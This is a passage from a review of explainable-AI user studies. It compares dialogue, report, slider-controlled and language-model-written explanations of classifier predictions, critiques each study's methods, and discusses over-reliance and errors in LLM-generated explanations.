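Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people and analysed data from 107 of them, 53 given the dialogue and 54 given the report. The groups did about equally well in the first phase, but in the last phase the dialogue group predicted the model's output significantly better (p = .004). The published test statistic implies that a random member of the dialogue group would outscore a random member of the report group about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the format made no difference. The p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .007, which is also significant.

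The groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the model or in how confident they were. They also did not differ on the altered copies, which they saw straight after the explanations. The advantage of dialogue appeared only at the end, perhaps because people remember an answer better when they chose the question. Mindlin and colleagues similarly suggest that choosing makes people think harder about the explanations.

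Another possibility is that the report worked badly. Mindlin and colleagues note in the study's preprint that people with the report often kept their original answers after the learning phase. No group went without explanations, so we can't tell from the experiment how much people learned from either format.

The exclusions are a bigger concern. The analysis excluded nearly half the recruits because they hadn't finished, had rushed, had failed attention checks or had justified their final answers with "Work Life Balance", a random feature the researchers had added as a trap. People who relied on that feature may have been careless, or they may have misunderstood the explanations. If one format caused more misunderstandings, excluding those people would distort the comparison. The paper doesn't break the exclusions down by group.

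### Which questions the best participants asked

Within the dialogue group, Mindlin and colleagues compared the 15 people who had the highest final scores with the 15 who had the lowest. (They call these groups the top and bottom 15%, but 15 of 53 is 28%.) In the preprint, they instead compared people who improved by at least three points with those who didn't improve, and found much the same pattern.

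High scorers asked far more often than low scorers what would happen if one feature changed. They typically began with the most important features and then explored single changes. Low scorers more often started with single changes and stopped sooner. Yet both groups rated the answers about single changes least useful.

This is weak evidence that ceteris paribus explanations teach people the most, whatever people think of them. Participants chose their own questions, and people who are interested in the task will probably both ask more and score higher. A simple count also favours the ceteris paribus question, because a person can ask it again for every feature, whereas the DiCE question has one answer per case. The final test had only ten items, so some of the 15 highest and 15 lowest scorers were in those groups partly by luck.

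The published paper also reports a correlation of 0.51 between final understanding and the number of questions about specific features, including questions about how values are spread. In the preprint, the researchers found no significant correlation of this kind, so the result seems to depend on how they analysed the data. Ranking the methods, or the orders in which to show them, would require an experiment that assigns them to people at random.

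The ratings may be low because people feel they have wasted a question when the answer is that the prediction stays the same. Many single changes have this result, including a change to Ana's marital status or hours.

### What the answers left out

The paper describes anchors as identifying "necessary conditions to keep the current prediction", but the conditions are sufficient, or nearly so. The sample answer does treat them as sufficient, since it tells the person that the prediction will stay the same if she keeps the conditions. But it omits the precision, so it presents a rule that may have exceptions as one that always holds.

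The wording of the question may add to the confusion, because "scope of change permitted" suggests that any change to the listed conditions would alter the result. Similarly, the DiCE question is about which attributes "would need to be different", although each scenario is only one way to switch the prediction.

The ceteris paribus answers were sentences, for example that a major investment gain would switch the prediction to over $50,000, so the study provides no evidence about ceteris paribus *plots*. Mindlin and colleagues measured only predictions, so we don't know how often participants drew the wrong conclusion from any of these sentences.

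### More control over the same explanations

Interactive explanations often give people more information as well as more control, so any benefit could come from either. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in a laboratory experiment with 64 students on technical courses (*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, 2026).

The students had 30 minutes to work out which of five features, labelled A to E, determined an outcome. They could choose among ten rows and generate sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked, using a modified DiCE without the diversity term. One group used fixed settings. For another, the program changed the settings at random each time. The third group had sliders to make a feature more or less likely to change, or to exclude it.

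| Settings | Correct answers (out of 10) | Felt understanding (out of 7) | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 7.7 | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Random | 7.7 | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| Controlled by the student | 7.4 | 3.1 | 12.8 |

Students who had sliders selected rows and generated counterfactuals about twice as often as those with fixed settings, but learned no more. They were also significantly more frustrated and felt they understood less. Kölmel and colleagues suspect that operating the sliders took effort that could have gone into studying the results.

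With about 21 students per group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The results are compatible with sliders raising scores by about 0.6 points or lowering scores by about 1.2, compared with fixed settings. The task was also fairly easy, which left little room for improvement. The groups did not have quite the same information either, because students with fixed settings could not see what happens when a feature is excluded.

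These results are compatible with the benefit of dialogue. Mindlin and colleagues let people choose among different kinds of answer in plain language, whereas the sliders adjusted the search that produced a single kind. Lay users probably find it easier to choose what to ask than to decide how an algorithm should look for the answer.

### Understanding a model and depending on it

Mindlin and colleagues' final test was a forward simulation, so a participant who simply came to agree with the model would score well. The test therefore can't detect *over-reliance*, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong.

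He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared ways of presenting explanations to 306 people who judged ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then could change their minds after seeing the advice of an AI that was right 70% of the time. A control group saw only the advice. The others also had explanations, including SHAP values, counterfactuals and a what-if tool, in one of four interfaces. One was a dashboard with tabs, one was a chat with preset options, and one was a similar chat that drew attention to the features the person had relied on. In the fourth, people could type anything, and a language model (GPT-4) chose an explanation method and wrote the reply.

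| Interface | Final decisions correct | Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | Kept their own answer when only they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with preset options | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Chat about the person's own reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| Chat with a language model | 63% | 48% | 11% |

Every kind of explanation made people more likely to give up a correct answer. This happened significantly more often with the language model than with the dashboard, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The AI was wrong on only three of the ten applications, so each person's figure in the last column depends on very few cases. The researchers also added the language-model group later, outside their preregistered plan. Its members spent an average of 62 minutes on the study,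 compared with 34 for the dashboard group, so tiredness may have contributed.

The tests in the paper found no significant difference in understanding between the dashboard and the two chats with preset options, although the abstract says people understood more with the chat interfaces. The language-model group did significantly worse than the other three groups on the only objective measure, which compared the three features people said had influenced *their own* decision with the features SHAP ranked highest. This is a poor test of understanding because someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would get a low score.

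He and colleagues blame the over-reliance on an illusion of explanatory depth. Their experiment didn't test this cause directly, but it did find that people who felt they understood more also relied on the AI more when it was wrong. *LLM-Mediated XAI Explanations* (2026) reports that, in a study of possible misinformation, explanations worded by a language model sped up decisions without causing over-reliance. But participants rarely used the chat, because they saw no clear benefit and feared it would confuse them.

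Future experiments could measure understanding and reliance separately. *Can Conversational Xai Improve User Performance?* (2026) proposes using an interpretable model with known, systematic errors. People who understand the model can correct those errors and outperform it, which they couldn't do by merely agreeing with it.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models remove the need for a fixed list of questions and can turn a table of counterfactuals into ordinary prose. But there is still little research on explanation dialogues. Mindlin, Beer and colleagues (2025) screened 1,339 publications for their review, *Beyond one-shot explanations*, and found only 14 that met their criteria.

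A good human explainer checks what the listener has understood and adapts. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025), Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues tested whether a language model does the same. With explicit instructions, the model checked people's understanding and built on it to some extent, which showed promise for helping them learn. But it did so inconsistently and without really adjusting to the person.

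More basically, the text must match the explanation it puts into words. Fredes and Vitrià (2024), in *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users*, had GPT-4o describe DiCE counterfactuals for a random forest trained on the Adult dataset. GPT-4o listed the apparent reasons the prediction flipped, wrote a short program to count how many counterfactuals contained each reason, and then wrote advice for the person whose prediction was being explained.

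Their printed example contains a serious error. One counterfactual changes a married blue-collar worker into a divorced professional. From this single row, GPT-4o derived the rules that being divorced leads to a higher income when occupation stays the same, and that having a professional job leads to a higher income when marital status stays the same. The row supports neither rule, because both features changed together. The counting step didn't catch the mistake because it checked only whether "divorced" and "professional" appeared, not whether either appeared without the other. The final advice to the user included the claim that divorced people have higher incomes even in the same occupation, which also turns a fact about the model into a claim about the world.

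The same error could easily affect Ana. If DiCE returned "with an investment gain, unmarried", a language model might list being unmarried as a reason for the better result, although it lowers her result by two points. Fredes and Vitrià tested their explanations by having GPT-4o use them to construct a new counterfactual. Ana's faulty explanation could still pass this test, because a row with both changes does flip the prediction. Fredes and Vitrià left evaluation by people for later.

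Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, asked people to compare a language model's answers with ones from fixed templates. They took 20 excerpts from dialogues about loans and diabetes, and had nine experts and 11 lay people rate both versions. The ratings for factual correctness, out of 5, were:

| Raters and type of explanation | Template | Language model |
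|---|---|---|
| Experts, all types | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Experts, counterfactuals | 4.49 | 3.68 |
| Experts, SHAP | 4.55 | 2.35 |
| Lay people, all types | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Lay people, SHAP | 3.91 | 3.29 |

In the table, all the differences for experts were significant, but neither difference for lay people was. Both groups found the language model's answers more plausible and more useful, and mostly preferred them. The SHAP errors occurred because the researchers had reversed the direction of some charts to make them easier for lay users, and the language model sometimes described the bars as if they had not been reversed.

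The study is small, with five answers of each type, and even the experts agreed very little on which answers were factually correct. A display fault also hid some of the SHAP charts from raters. The templates were sometimes stiff and technical, which probably helped the language model's answers score better on plausibility and preference. Developers have since released far more capable models, so the error rate may be out of date, but fluent mistakes from any model are still hard for lay readers to detect.

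Smoother text may also help some people more than others. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) presents a chatbot that turns counterfactuals about heart disease into recommendations. In a test with 34 non-experts, people who had used chatbots before made better use of it than novices. The design limits what the language model can get wrong. The counterfactual search may change only features a patient can act on, fixed rules remove advice that makes no medical sense, and a language model then judges whether the remaining advice is practical.

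Templates can also produce readable text without a language model. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used a template to write SHAP explanations, listing the features that support a prediction and then those against it. They trained one version of each model on features that people had rated as easy to understand. Participants preferred the explanations from this version in direct comparisons, though separate ratings showed no significant difference. Choosing clearer features could help a little even when the template stays the same.

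### Choosing explanations that correct each other

In a dialogue, users have to ask for the information that would correct a misunderstanding, but someone who feels sure of a wrong conclusion has no reason to keep asking. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose choosing a second explanation in advance to supply the missing information that people are most likely to guess wrongly.

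The second explanation should add something new, preferably at a different level of detail. It should repeat little of the first but share enough with it for people to connect the two. Xuan and colleagues express the balance as

information gain = H(*Y*) − I(*X*; *Y*)

where H(*Y*) is the amount of intelligible information in the second explanation and I(*X*; *Y*) is the amount it shares with the first. They recommend pairing a feature attribution with a counterfactual. The counterfactual shows a change that works, which an attribution can't, and the attribution shows that features the counterfactual leaves alone may still matter.

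The LIME chart and the counterfactual together suit Ana fairly well. The chart shows that the classifier uses her marital status, which the counterfactual "with a degree" omits, and the counterfactual shows that a degree would be enough to change the prediction. But neither shows that she must keep working at least 40 hours.

The formula is harder to apply than it looks, because Xuan and colleagues don't settle how to measure information. They mention length and the number of features as possible guides. If we count features, Ana's counterfactual contains one, and her LIME chart already includes it, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. This count leaves out the fact that changing this one feature flips the prediction, which is why the counterfactual is worth adding.

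They also reject pairing rules with counterfactuals, which they consider largely redundant. This is reasonable if the person has every exact rule or every minimal counterfactual, since each set determines the other, but people usually get only one or two. Ana's unmarried colleague, who also has no degree and no gain, might read the rule "no gain, no degree" and assume getting a degree would change his result. It wouldn't, and the counterfactual "with an investment gain" would at least give him a change that works.

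Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested any pair with users. They plan to compare complementary explanations with a plain statement of what each explanation does not show. It may be hard to improve on the plain statement, because it takes less reading than a second explanation. Tešić and Hahn's short note about correlation also reduced one kind of false conclusion, at least for a few minutes.
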